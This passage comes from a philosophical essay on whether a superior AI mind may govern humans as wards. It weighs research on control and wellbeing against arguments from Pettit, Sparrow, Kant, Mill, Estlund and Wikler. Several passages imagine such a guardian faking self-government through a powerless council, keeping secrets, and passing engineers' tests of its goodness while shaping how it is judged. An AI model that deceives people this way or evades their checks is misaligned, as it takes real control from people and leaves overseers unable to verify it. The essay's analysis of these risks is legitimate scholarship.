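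There are reasons to doubt that control did all of this. Many of the communities are tiny. Even at a rate of 120 suicides per 100,000, a village with 100 young people would have none in five years more often than not. Pooling villages reduces this problem, but few communities had all six markers. Some of the causation may also run the other way, since a community in the middle of a wave of suicides may have no energy left to run a land claim or a school board. Wealth, remoteness and trust between families could affect both control and suicide rates. Chandler and Lalonde interpreted the markers as signs of cultural continuity, a people's sense that its past and future belong together, and control was only part of that.

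Even so, the finding is hard to dismiss, because it is large and because rates differed enormously among communities that governments had treated in broadly similar ways. Poverty and colonisation alone cannot explain why teenagers died in one village and not in another nearby. A cautious reading is that communities able to run their own affairs were much safer for young people, but nobody knows how much safer a given community would become if it were given its own police force.

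### How large is the benefit?

Outside these unusual settings, measured effects are mostly modest. Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) combined 41 studies, many of them with children, and found that being offered a choice raised people's interest in a task by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. That would move someone in the middle of the group up to about the 62nd percentile. Kivimäki and colleagues (2012) pooled data on almost 200,000 European workers and found that people with demanding jobs and little control over their work had a 23 per cent higher risk of coronary heart disease, though such jobs differ from others in many ways.

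Political control is even harder to measure. Frey and Stutzer (2000) surveyed some 6,000 residents of Switzerland, where cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a referendum, and found that people were happier in cantons with more direct democracy. The difference was smaller among foreigners, who live under the same laws but cannot vote. This suggests that taking part in politics has value beyond the laws it produces, which would support the case for self-government. But when Dorn and colleagues (2008) used other Swiss data and controlled for cultural differences between cantons, they found no robust link between direct democracy and happiness.

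Some control is probably good for people and animals, and the effect seems to range from small to, perhaps, very large where people have lost nearly everything else. The claim that wards die sooner when they lack control has much weaker support than its fame suggests. Control over more decisions is also not always better. Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) interviewed French and American parents whose babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents, who had usually made the decision themselves, reported more guilt and distress than the French parents, whose doctors had usually made it.

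### Would a feeling of control be enough?

Around 1970, David Glass and Jerome Singer exposed people to bursts of loud noise while they worked. They gave some participants a button that would stop the noise, but asked them not to use it unless they had to. Those participants almost never pressed it, so they heard as much noise as the others, yet afterwards they persisted longer at insoluble puzzles and made fewer proofreading mistakes. The button helped because people believed they could stop the noise, so a disconnected button would presumably have helped as much, as long as nobody pressed it.

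The meta-analysis by Patall and her colleagues supports the same conclusion. Choices that made no difference to the task, such as which colour of pen to use, increased people's interest more than choices about the task itself. Langer and Rodin's residents changed after a speech and a few small freedoms, while the administrator kept all her authority. Voting may also work partly because people believe their votes count. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) had people play a game in which each player could gain by cheating the others, and let them vote on a penalty for cheating. A computer sometimes ignored the votes and decided itself. The same penalty produced more cooperation when players knew that their votes had brought it in, though they could not have told if the experimenters had lied about who decided.

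A superior mind would be well placed to use this. It could make the powerless council in the town under the Animal Welfare Act far more convincing, with close votes and small victories, while steering every outcome that mattered. It could leave room for mistakes, since people who never fail soon suspect that something is wrong. It could also set the residents problems at the right level of difficulty so that they acquired skills, which would supply most of what Špinka thinks a pampered animal lacks. Some of the other benefits of control do not depend on people believing they have it. Tribal foresters did better than federal ones because they cared more about the result and probably knew the forest better. A guardian that cared deeply and knew everything relevant could match them on both counts.

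One practical objection is that the residents might find out their control was never real. Schulz's follow-up and the monkeys with disconnected levers suggest that this discovery, or a loss of control, would hurt them badly. Another is that past guardians have been poor judges of how their wards felt, so people would be wise to demand real control as insurance. These are good reasons to distrust a guardian of ordinary ability. They weaken as the guardian gets better at predicting people and keeping secrets, and the guardian considered here is far better at both than any human.

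So an argument for self-government that rests only on welfare has a serious weakness. It treats control as a means, and any substitute that works equally well would do. If the feeling of control produces the benefit, then evidence that control is good for people is, strictly, a reason for the guardian to produce the feeling. Stronger evidence would not help. Even if researchers proved that every item on Chandler and Lalonde's list saved lives, and a welfare floor then included the list, the guardian could meet it with institutions that looked and felt like self-government but gave people no control.

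Most people would probably object to living in such a town, even if told that they would never discover the truth and would be happier there. Some of them may not believe the promise. But Botti and her colleagues found a similar reluctance among parents who had suffered from having to decide about their child's life support. The parents disliked having had to choose, but they also disliked the thought of someone else choosing for them.

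## Is a ward wronged if the guardian is kind?

Anyone who would refuse to live in that town, however happy it made them, needs to explain what is wrong with it. Since the residents are well cared for, any complaint they have must be about their relation to whoever runs it. Philosophers have explained that complaint in different ways, and some deny that the residents have one.

### Living at someone's pleasure

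In 1958 the philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished two ideas of freedom. A person has negative liberty when nobody interferes with her, and positive liberty when she controls her own life. *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper on artificial intelligence and political freedom, recounts how some later thinkers argued that this pair overlooks an important kind of unfreedom. Their standard example is an enslaved person whose master is kind or lazy and never gives her an order. Nobody interferes with her, but her master could at any time. Philip Pettit, the best known of these thinkers, calls her condition domination. His view is known as republicanism, after the Roman republic.

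Under Pettit's 1997 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. A power is arbitrary if its holder can use it or not as he pleases, and nothing forces him to follow the interests of those affected as they themselves see them. A kind master therefore dominates others even if he never interferes with them. A tax interferes with citizens but does not dominate them if they can challenge and change the law behind it.

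Sparrow applies this definition to superior minds. Such a mind could interfere in almost any human choice, and nothing would force it to respect people's own view of their interests, so it would dominate them even if it never used this power. He argues that this is true even of a friendly machine that would interfere only for people's good. He compares it to a benevolent dictator, whose subjects lose their freedom as soon as he decides that they should. He follows Pettit in holding that interference is compatible with freedom only if the people affected can effectively contest it.

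The machine might instead ask people what they wanted and then do it, like a civil service. Sparrow thinks this idea has some merit, since people can use AI as a tool. But a government must not only listen and explain itself but also lose its power if it fails to convince people, and the final guarantee of this is that citizens can overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence mostly assume that a superior mind could defeat any attempt to overthrow it.

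A machine that would never want to harm anyone is the hardest case for him. He admits it pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but still thinks people would be unfree, because the machine could harm them if it wanted to. Only a machine that could not act against humanity's interests would leave people free, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts anyone could build one, or that it would count as a genuine agent. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous, because its idea of human interests might be slightly wrong.

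Pettit also offers an "eyeball test". Free citizens, rich or poor, can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, because none of them holds arbitrary power over the rest. Sparrow argues that humans could not do this with a superintelligence. They would have good reason to please it, as cats and dogs please the people who feed them, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. He adds that many women and employees already know what such a relationship is like.

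The eyeball test works only if people sense their position accurately. A superior mind that could run a convincing but powerless council could also put its wards completely at ease. Their comfort would therefore be weak evidence that they were not dominated, though fear would still be evidence that they were.

Sparrow concludes that work on making AI friendly is a distraction, and that if research might produce a superintelligence, people should reconsider doing it at all. He does not propose a better minimum standard of treatment. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, as Minsky imagined, but he regards that prospect as a threat.

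### Are Costa Ricans free?

Costa Rica has had no army since 1948, and the United States could occupy it quickly. Costa Ricans could not prevent this or overthrow the American government. On a strict reading of Sparrow's standard, they live at the mercy of the United States and are unfree in the way that a pet is. Yet they elect their governments, write their own laws and live about as long as Americans do, so a standard that classes them with pets leaves out something important.

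Individual citizens raise the same difficulty. One voter cannot overthrow her government, and neither can a small minority that always loses elections. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Simpson argues that a large enough group of people could always gang up on anyone, so nobody is free in Pettit's sense. Pettit's defenders can reply that a crowd that has not formed is not an agent and so has no power over anyone. This reply does not help Costa Rica, because the United States is already an organised agent.

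A better reply is that domination comes in degrees, as Pettit says. An American president who wanted to occupy Costa Rica would have to reckon with Congress, voters, other governments and the cost of holding the country. A superior mind might face nothing comparable. That difference is serious, but it means that the amount of unchecked power matters, so a floor that added checks would make people freer even if it never fully met the standard. Sparrow's all-or-nothing framing hides this possibility, which may be why he considers only whether to build superintelligence.

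A people can also be dominated without being wards. The United States has a great deal of power over Costa Rica but does not decide what Costa Rican schools teach. Palau under trusteeship was both dominated and a ward. Humans living near superior minds might fail Sparrow's test, as Costa Ricans do, and still run their own affairs.

The comparison with Costa Rica may be too comforting. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, agrees that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate people who had no effective control over it. But he points out that theories like Pettit's implicitly assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, since people can contest a decision only if they can tell that it is arbitrary. Costa Ricans would recognise a blockade and could explain to the world what was wrong with it, but humans might not notice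 a superior mind's interference. The usual republican remedies, such as replacing officials or narrowing their mandate, would not help much, because the domination would come from the gap in ability, not the institution's design.

Rost concludes, plausibly, that this problem needs new theory. It strengthens Sparrow's claim that superior minds would dominate people, since people would have even less control than in Pettit's examples. But Sparrow's claim that this amounts to slavery gets much of its force from human masters and slaves, who were in fact equals, and it is less clear how bad domination is when the parties really do differ so much.

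### If God exists, are we pets?

People have thought for a long time about how to live under a mind far greater than their own, and many of them have hoped that there is one. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, uses this against Sparrow. He sets out Sparrow's argument in four lines:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, so we should not want it to exist if we do not want to be dominated.
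4. We should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, because the God of the Old Testament, who had a part in the death of Job's children, would make the comparison too easy. Swinburne thinks such a being must therefore be good, because it would know the best action and nothing irrational could stop it from taking it.

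Sparrow's reasons apply surprisingly well to God. God may be benevolent, but people cannot control God's interference, overthrow God, or look God in the eye as an equal. Luck also uses the comparison to question Sparrow's doubt about machines that cannot want to do harm. Most theists do not think that being unable to want evil makes God less of an agent, and an ordinary person is not less of an agent for being unable to want to torture a child for fun.

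So people who want God to exist must reject one of the premises, and Luck recommends rejecting the first. To support this, he describes two possible futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps humanity develop technologies that transform it, and humans slowly become decadent. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has, or might soon have, its own superintelligence. In one future the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other it can, and it stops the attack. Only the second machine dominates humanity, but the second future is clearly better.

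Luck concludes that people should want to be optimally rather than maximally free, meaning as free as possible without ruling out interference by an agent that would interfere only when it was right to do so. He stresses that this agent must also weigh the loss of freedom against interfering. It should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not step in because a parent has scolded a child slightly too harshly.

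His argument from God will not persuade everyone. Thomas Nagel, an atheist philosopher, wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God and did not want the universe to be like that. Someone who shares that feeling can accept that Sparrow's argument applies to God and see no problem with that.

The two futures have a different weakness. The machine steps in to save the aliens, and almost everybody thinks that a power may stop people from attacking others. Nobody calls it paternalism when police arrest an armed robber. The example therefore supports a guardian that prevents atrocities, but gives little support to one that decides where people live, what they eat or how they treat their illnesses. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold make a related point in an essay for their university. They count losing the freedom to keep slaves or to send children to work in factories as progress. They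 are much less sure about losing the freedom to favour one's own community, and they worry about a future in which people live in "a well-curated moral zoo" without noticing the fences.

### Who checks that the guardian is good?

The comparison also depends on the reader knowing that the machine is right, which the humans in the story do not know. In a third future, the machine might mistake a harmless expedition for a planned massacre and stop it. People would see the same intervention and hear the same explanation as if the threat had been real. The American judges in *Lone Wolf* avoided the same difficulty by presuming that Congress had acted in good faith.

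Swinburne defines God in a way that entails goodness, so nobody has to check whether his God is good. Engineers would have to test whether a machine is good, and a superior mind could probably pass their tests even if it were not. Rost notes that people could not safely rely on its record either, because it could anticipate and shape the measures they used to judge it.

Luck says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. He claims that if it were, the loss of freedom would not make its existence bad. That claim is hard to refute, but it is of limited use to anyone drafting minimum protections for wards, who will not know whether the condition holds. Sparrow's position protects people from a bad guardian, but it gives up everything a good one could do for them.

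In *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, a short reply to Luck, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call his approach highly problematic if people understand how such a machine works, and even more problematic if they do not. The second claim seems right. The first is harder to accept, because understanding a machine well enough to verify its motives would be the best evidence Luck could ask for.

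### Parents and their power

Luck's other example is parenthood. Parents have enormous power over their children, who did not agree to it, and most people think this is fine. He cites *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* (2020), in which Gheaus argues that removing this domination entirely would deprive children of things that matter more, including adequate care and intimacy with the people who raise them. If parents may dominate their children, domination is at least sometimes permissible.

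Gheaus is much more critical of parents than this suggests. She thinks they should have only as much power as children's own interests require, and that they now have far more. She would take away their power to refuse beneficial medical treatment such as vaccination, and their right to express their own values through a child where this harms the child. She objects above all to their power to keep other adults from forming close relationships with the child. To end that power, she suggests compulsory early day care and a secular form of godparenting, so that every child would have lasting relationships with adults outside the family. She thinks republicans should accept some loss in children's other interests if this reduces the domination.

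Under her standard, no single superior mind would hold all the power over a human community, and outsiders would have regular access to the community. The guardian could not use its wards for its own purposes. The wards would make more decisions as they became able to, as she thinks children should. Luck borrows her conclusion that some domination is acceptable, but her conditions are more useful to anyone designing minimum protections for wards.

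Gheaus also explains why children are a special case. Republicans have understood arbitrary power as power that no publicly known procedure constrains, power that the people under it do not control, or power that fails to serve their interests. She argues that only the last fits children well, because they do not yet have the authority to settle such matters for themselves.

Much of the dispute between Sparrow and his critics depends on which of these meanings of arbitrary power applies to adults. A reliably kind guardian might not dominate anyone if arbitrary power is power that fails to serve people's interests, but the guardian does dominate them if it is power they do not control. Sparrow's argument requires the second meaning, and adults' authority over their own lives is a good reason to accept it. Luck explicitly does not claim that humans are to a superior mind what children are to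 adults. Without that claim, the example of parents shows that domination can be justified in some cases, but not that a superior mind's domination of humans is justified.

### Kant on the fatherly ruler

In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, Immanuel Kant wrote that nobody may force another person to be happy in a particular way, and that everyone may seek happiness as they see fit as long as they leave others the same freedom. He called a government that treats its subjects as a father treats young children "the greatest despotism thinkable". Its subjects must wait for the ruler to decide how they should be happy, and they depend on his kindness to want them to be happy at all.

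The second complaint is close to Pettit's, since the subjects depend on someone's goodwill. The complaint about deciding what happiness is would remain even if the goodwill never ended. The fatherly ruler claims to know better than his subjects how they should live, and he acts on that claim, whereas a king who takes their money for a new palace treats them badly without claiming this. On Kant's view, then, the kindness is part of what makes the fatherly ruler's rule offensive.

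This account permits more than Sparrow's. A superior mind with overwhelming power could satisfy it by using that power only to keep people from violating one another's freedom, so Kant could probably have accepted the machine that stops humanity's attack on the aliens. He did not require that people be able to overthrow their rulers, and in the same essay he denied that subjects may ever rebel, even against a tyrant. The main protection he left them was the freedom to criticise in print, which would do very little against a guardian that could out-argue everyone.

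Kant defended everyone's freedom from paternal rule, but he excluded most adults from voting on the laws because he thought women, domestic servants and many labourers were not independent enough. Superior minds could likewise adopt his principle and apply it selectively.

### Well-governed colonies

Defenders of colonial rule often pointed to roads, hospitals and courts. Critics usually answer that these came with massacres and stolen land. That is true, but it leaves open whether colonial rule would have been acceptable without the massacres and theft. In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), the political theorist Lea Ypi argues that colonisers wronged the colonised by creating a political association with them without giving them an equal and reciprocal say in its terms. On her account, good treatment does not remove this wrong, and the wrong does not depend on the colonised having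 a special title to their land.

On this view, how people get a floor matters as well as what it contains. Suppose two floors guarantee the same homes, votes and courts, but humans negotiated the first, while superior minds granted the second without consulting them. Ypi's account counts only against the second. It also raises a problem for humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest agreeing on humanity's share early and creating digital minds that want to respect it. If those minds have moral status, humans would be setting the terms of a shared society for beings that had no say in them, which is uncomfortably close to what the colonisers did.

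Anna Stilz, another political theorist, distinguishes people's interests as "takers" of government from their interests as "makers" of it. As takers they want security, rights and decent services, and as makers they want to be able to recognise the institutions that coerce them as their own work, reflecting their judgments and priorities. Suppose the United States had kept its occupation zone in Germany after 1949 and governed it permanently, with fair courts and generous pensions. The Germans there would still have had a strong complaint, however their pensions compared with those in the new Federal Republic.

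For Stilz, the interest in being a maker has limits. A people's claim to govern itself depends on its protecting basic rights, so the occupation of Germany could be justified at first. But it had to end once Germans could sustain a decent government, even if the Americans would have run a better one. A welfare floor covers what Stilz calls taker interests, and could do so generously, but an agency-preserving floor would also cover the maker interest.

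In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defends his account against a view somewhat like Ypi's. His critic thinks people should object to subordination, or inferiority, and that republicans should make its absence their ideal in place of non-domination. The difference could matter a great deal for humans. Nothing they could do would make them as able as a superior mind, and perhaps nothing could free them entirely from its power. But being less able than someone does not have to mean ranking below them. For example, a professor of economics and a voter who cannot follow a budget have one vote each.

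### Is a good life enough?

Many people would find all of this overwrought. A commenter on the blog thezvi writes that he never wants to fly the plane he is travelling on, unless the pilot is incompetent or has turned against him. He is the pilot's pet in the sense that she could crash the plane into a mountain, but he wants to arrive safely and is glad she is in charge. On this view, freedom is a tool that is valuable because people usually know their own preferences and dislike taking orders, and it loses its value once someone else can do the job better.

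Part of the answer is in the comment, which adds that the pilot is still accountable to society. The passenger also chose where to go, hands over only one task for a few hours, and gets off at the end. A closer parallel to wardship would be a pilot who picked the destination, could not be dismissed and never landed. Still, a defender of this view can say that most passengers never use these safeguards and would not miss them if every flight were perfect.

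Cochrane (2009), in *Do Animals Have an Interest in Liberty?*, accepts something like this view for most animals. Someone has an interest in a thing if it makes her life go better for her. He argues that most animals have only an instrumental interest in liberty, because freedom helps them avoid suffering or get what they want. Such an animal therefore loses nothing by being kept if its other interests are met. He thinks people owe animals far more than any current law requires, but not necessarily liberation.

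Cochrane thinks humans are different, and gives two examples. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank has a pleasant life, good friends and a loving wife, but his friends and wife are actors in a television programme about him. Most people think he would be better off knowing the truth, even if it made him less happy. The other example is a woman raised in slavery to want nothing except to serve her master. She gets everything she wants, but most people still think freedom would be better for her. Cochrane concludes that liberty is good in itself for beings that can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life, as most adult humans can. He calls this capacity autonomy, and thinks it supports an interest in all three kinds of liberty, including freedom from domination.

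The examples are persuasive but not decisive. Truman's producers exploit him for profit, and that is surely part of what disgusts people. The case would be less clear if a guardian had built the town purely for Truman's sake. The enslaved woman raises a deeper problem. Freedom would bring her neither pleasure nor anything she wants, so it is fair to ask how it would be good *for her*. One answer is that a life goes well only through pleasure that comes from governing oneself, or through the satisfaction of freely chosen desires. Cochrane replies that this already admits that liberty matters in itself, which seems correct. Someone who thinks only pleasant experiences make a life good can still reject the conclusion, but must then accept that Truman should stay in the studio.

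If Cochrane is right, Wozniak's comparison fails because a dog with plenty of steak may have everything that is good for a dog, while a person in that position would still lack something that is good for a person. That lack need not outweigh everything else. Someone starving in a civil war might reasonably take a place in the town. Cochrane allows for such choices, since he thinks people may hand over authority over parts of their lives if they want to. He also presumes against paternalism towards anyone capable of autonomy whose choices do not infringe on other people's freedom.

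A guardian could find more support in Cochrane's exceptions. He thinks paternalism can be right for people such as addicts and children because they are not in full command of the options in their lives. A superior mind could conclude that ordinary adults are not in full command either, given how far advertising, habit and mood shape their decisions. It might also be able to examine and revise its own values in ways no human can, and decide that liberty is good in itself only for beings with that ability. By that standard, liberty would not be good in itself for humans, just as Cochrane thinks it is not for most animals.

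The best answer is that his argument sets a threshold, not a ranking. Adults meet it because they can form and revise their own idea of a good life, even if something else does so better. But a superior mind might place the threshold elsewhere, so it would be safer for humans to argue for a low one. One critic does this in *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty*, arguing that any being capable of agency has an interest in liberty that deserves protection by a right. In *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination*, Allen and von Essen use republican ideas to argue that animals should be free from human domination while still living in a community with humans. Either position would protect people however far superior minds surpassed them, but anyone relying on it would also have to explain why people may keep elephants in zoos.

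## Does knowing better give anyone the right to govern?

Adults may clear every reasonable threshold of ability and still decide worse than a superior mind would. Many people feel that this gap must give the superior mind some title to decide for them. Arguments to that effect usually run together three claims:

- the superior mind's interests weigh more than human interests;
- it judges human interests better than humans do;
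- it may therefore decide for humans.

A being's interests could matter more than other people's, it could know better than they do what is good for them, or it could have the right to govern them. Any of these could be true without the others. A super-patient's headaches could matter more than anyone else's, and it could still be a poor judge of what humans need. A family doctor usually knows better than her patients what would be good for their health, although her interests matter no more than theirs. An elected mayor has the right to make decisions for voters who are wiser than she is.

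### What heavier interests would justify

Philosophers have thought hardest about whether some beings' interests matter more than others' in cases of life and death. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals. Most people consider human beings inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice one of them to benefit others, but also accept that killing one innocent person could be right if it were the only way to save a large enough number from murder. If that number is about a thousand, McMahan finds it fairly plausible that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons would justify killing one ordinary person, and that it might take saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000, to justify killing one supra-person.

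The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that any being could have this higher status. He argues that more reason or foresight would only make someone an enhanced person, and that people already differ greatly in these abilities but are still equals. McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about beings who only have more of the abilities we already have. But human self-consciousness seems to have emerged from improvements in capacities that animals have, so further improvement might produce another new capacity, such as the power to feel another person's experiences while reflecting on them from one's own point of view. McMahan concedes that these speculations prove nothing.

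Even if he is right about all of it, his numbers only show whom to save in a catastrophe, not who should choose where ordinary people live or what they study. In a hospital, the patient in the worst pain has the strongest claim on the next dose of morphine, but no right to choose another patient's treatment.

It would also be odd for a guardian to cite its own heavier interests, because a guardian claims to decide for its wards' good. If a superior mind took half of humanity's land because it could enjoy the land more, it would be making a claim about fair shares. That claim might be good, but it would give the mind no reason to manage the people on the other half.

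### What makes you boss?

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) argues that expertise does not bring authority with it. Better judgement looks like a more promising basis for rule because people sensibly defer to experts every day, but Estlund calls the leap from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" By authority he means a moral power to require things of people by commanding them, which is different from the power to make them obey.

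His example is a doctor. Patients are wise to follow her advice, but her right to treat them comes mainly from their consent. A surgeon who drugged a reluctant patient and took out his diseased appendix would have no right to do so, even though the diagnosis was correct.

Politics is harder, because most people have never consented to their government. Estlund debated this with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought economists understood policy better than voters did. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund considered the premise such an argument needs, that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. Catholics would then have a right to rule if Catholicism were true, and if they were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether it was. He proposed instead that expertise can justify power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the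 claim to expertise. Objections from people who are crazy or vicious would not count.

Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", when true, is a far better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test looked very close to a circular defence of democracy.

Estlund's test has another weakness when applied to superior minds. He conjectured that no ranking of people by political knowledge would ever be generally acceptable. That is believable for humans, since the supposed experts have their own class, religion and interests. But if a superior mind had correctly predicted floods, epidemics and bank failures for fifty years, a reasonable person could hardly deny that it knew more. *Political Authority and Expertise* argues that political questions are often too complex for anyone to have robust expertise,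 but this too may be true only of human experts.

The doctor's case holds even when nobody doubts the expert's knowledge. A surgeon knows more about appendixes than her patient does, but she still needs his consent. People who want to resist a superior mind's rule should therefore rely more on the doctor's case than on reasonable doubt about that mind's expertise.

Estlund suggests, however, that a refusal to consent may sometimes be void, just as consent given at gunpoint is. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders an uninjured passenger to help the wounded. It would be wrong of the passenger to refuse her authority, so his refusal does not free him from it. A superior mind could claim emergency powers over humans on similar grounds, but the passenger's duty comes from the needs of other people. The example does not suggest that she could give him orders about matters that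 concern only him, such as his diet.

Estlund cares whether governments decide well. If only fairness mattered, he points out, people could pass laws by tossing a coin. He compares government to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is mistaken, partly because trials do much better than chance. By the same reasoning, a human council might keep its authority while making many more mistakes than a superior mind, as long as it decided tolerably well and the residents had good reason not to accept the superior mind as their ruler.

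### Mill's rule and his exception

John Stuart Mill wrote the best-known rule against governing people for their own good, though he also supplied an excuse for doing it. In *On Liberty* (1859) he held that society may interfere with an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Cholbi (2016) notes in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* that Mill lets people reason with someone they think is making a mistake, try to persuade him or plead with him, but not force him.

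In *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two kinds of argument behind Mill's rule against interfering with adults for their own good. The first is the utilitarian argument that adults usually know their own circumstances better than officials do and care more about them, so interference tends to go wrong. This creates only a presumption against interference, which a superior mind could overturn by getting better results. The second is that choosing for oneself has value of its own. A person's way of living is best for him partly because he chose it, and this would remain true however good someone else's plan was. Even this argument permits some interference. Mill would not enforce a contract by which a man sold himself into slavery, because the man would be using his freedom to give up all his later choices.

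Mill exempted children and "barbarians" from his rule against coercing people for their own good, because he thought liberty helps only people whom free discussion can improve. He defended despotism over "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them. He had worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

Indians clearly passed Mill's test, as the peoples of the Americas had passed Vitoria's. In 1823, the year Mill joined the Company, the Bengali reformer Rammohun Roy petitioned against its new restrictions on the press. But India's rulers applied the test themselves. Resolution 1514 later removed that problem for colonies in general. A superior mind that thought thousands of times faster than humans might conclude that free discussion improves them too slowly to be worth waiting for.

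### When the city gets too hard

Mill took it for granted that adults would stay competent. Daniel Wikler, a philosopher who has written about paternalism towards people with mild intellectual disabilities, thinks that a person's competence depends on the people around them. He observes that people with these disabilities don't seem slow on some farms, but do as soon as they move to the city, because the majority has arranged city life to suit itself (quoted in Hanson's *Future Incompetence*, 2009). They need supervision there, so the city takes away some of their rights to protect them. A humane city leaves them as much choice as their safety allows, but it doesn't accept an inalienable right to run their own lives if that right would rule out every arrangement that puts them at a disadvantage.

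Wikler then supposes that most people, but not all, have their intelligence greatly enhanced. The enhanced majority would rebuild society for minds like theirs. Rent might change every minute under a formula with ten thousand terms, and a tenant who did not follow it might lose her savings in a morning. Ordinary people would now be like the farm workers in the city. Wikler asks whether this majority could rightly take away ordinary people's civil rights for humanitarian reasons, and answers, "In a word: yes".

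*Human Enhancement*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports Wikler's conclusion that ordinary people have no secure right to self-determination under either of two ways of understanding competence. If competence means keeping up with other people, they lose it when others become cleverer. If it means being able to handle the tasks of everyday life, they lose it when those tasks get harder. They could demand that society stay simple enough for them, but this might be unfair to enhanced people, who would have to live more simply for their sake.

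Hanson, an economist with a chapter in the same book, turns this into a test for paternalists. Anyone who thinks a superior mind justifies ruling other people's lives should say whether they would accept being ruled by enhanced people. One reader answered "No." A person who agrees has to reconsider how societies treat people whom courts judge incompetent, many of whom would rather have help making decisions than a guardian who makes them.

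Wikler moves too quickly from needing help to losing rights. The tenant could keep her rights if the law let her cancel a bad contract within a month, or required landlords to offer a simple one. The majority would have to pay for this, and he is right that what it owes must have some limit. But the cost matters less as the majority grows richer. The economy of digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom describe could keep a plain version of every contract for a few billion humans at very little expense.

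It also matters who made the city hard to live in. In *Kagama*, the Supreme Court based the government's power over Native nations on a weakness that the government had largely caused. An enhanced majority that redesigned the rental market and then cited the tenant's confusion as a reason to govern her would be doing something similar, even if it never meant to confuse her.

Michael Gentzel's *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) argues that classical liberalism, which strictly limits what a state may do to competent adults, lets the competent restrict the incompetent for their own good but does not let the enhanced restrict the normal. He is right that the two cases differ. A liberal state does not put a man under guardianship because his neighbours are cleverer, so the size of the gap in intelligence cannot justify restrictions by the enhanced either.

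This answers the version of Wikler's argument that compares people with their neighbours, but not the version about harder tasks. The tenant who loses her savings cannot manage her affairs, which is the ground on which courts now appoint guardians. Gentzel's liberal would have to define competence differently, for example as the ability to understand one's options when someone explains them properly and to judge them by one's own values. The tenant has that ability in any city, but so do many people who now live under guardians, and a liberal who used this definition to protect himself would have to protect them too.

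Gentzel's reply succeeds on those terms as an argument, but it would restrain only a majority that accepted liberal principles, and those principles may not keep such a majority from forming. *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement* (Bognar 2025) describes how an enhanced elite and a vast ordinary underclass could develop inside a decent liberal democracy.

### Is the minimum arbitrary?

Gentzel needs a threshold of competence above which everybody has equal authority over their own life. Hospitals already use one. Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching decision-making capacity*, explain that doctors look for four abilities: to understand the information, to appreciate one's own situation, to reason about the options and to communicate a choice. Each ability comes in degrees, but doctors judge that a patient either has decision-making capacity or lacks it. Patients who have it may refuse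 treatment, even foolishly, and the hospital brings in a surrogate for those who lack it. A review they cite found that about 3 per cent of healthy elderly people lacked capacity, compared with 44 per cent of nursing-home residents.

In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, den Hartogh (2015) says that how well someone understands a decision is a matter of fact, but whether they understand it well enough to decide for themselves is a moral judgement. People judged competent gain the authority to make their own decisions. This authority is most useful to people who are wrong, because a patient who makes the choice everyone else would have made needs no right to make it. Den Hartogh also defends the presumption that adults are competent until there is reason for doubt, because without it people could not treat one another as equals.

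Most adults are now well above the line. But if minds existed that were as far above adults as adults are above toddlers, adults and toddlers would be close together near the bottom of a graph of ability, and drawing a line between them might look like special pleading. McMahan raises this suspicion about moral status. He finds it "too congenial to be true" that there should be just one threshold, with every human being after birth above it, equal to any supra-person, and every animal below it. He thinks there might be a second threshold that only supra-persons reach.

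The comparison is weakened because competence, unlike status, can be judged by the minimum needed for a particular job. Here the job is to understand what the options would mean for one's own life and to care which of them happens. A racing driver is much better than an ordinary motorist, but the motorist still drives well enough for a licence. Wikler could reply that the roads might change. If every other car did 500 kilometres an hour, a sensible government would ban human drivers, mainly because they would kill other people, but the former drivers could still choose where to go.

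The right to decide for oneself is less secure when the ability it requires varies with the decision, as it does in hospitals. A patient needs little decision-making ability to choose between painkillers but a lot to refuse life-saving treatment. Roberts (2018), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, defends this practice and ties the minimum ability to the risk of the decision. That is reasonable among humans, who more or less agree about which decisions are risky. But a superior mind would see risks that nobody else had noticed in choices such as what career to pursue or what to eat, and by honestly reporting them it could raise the minimum until no human met it.

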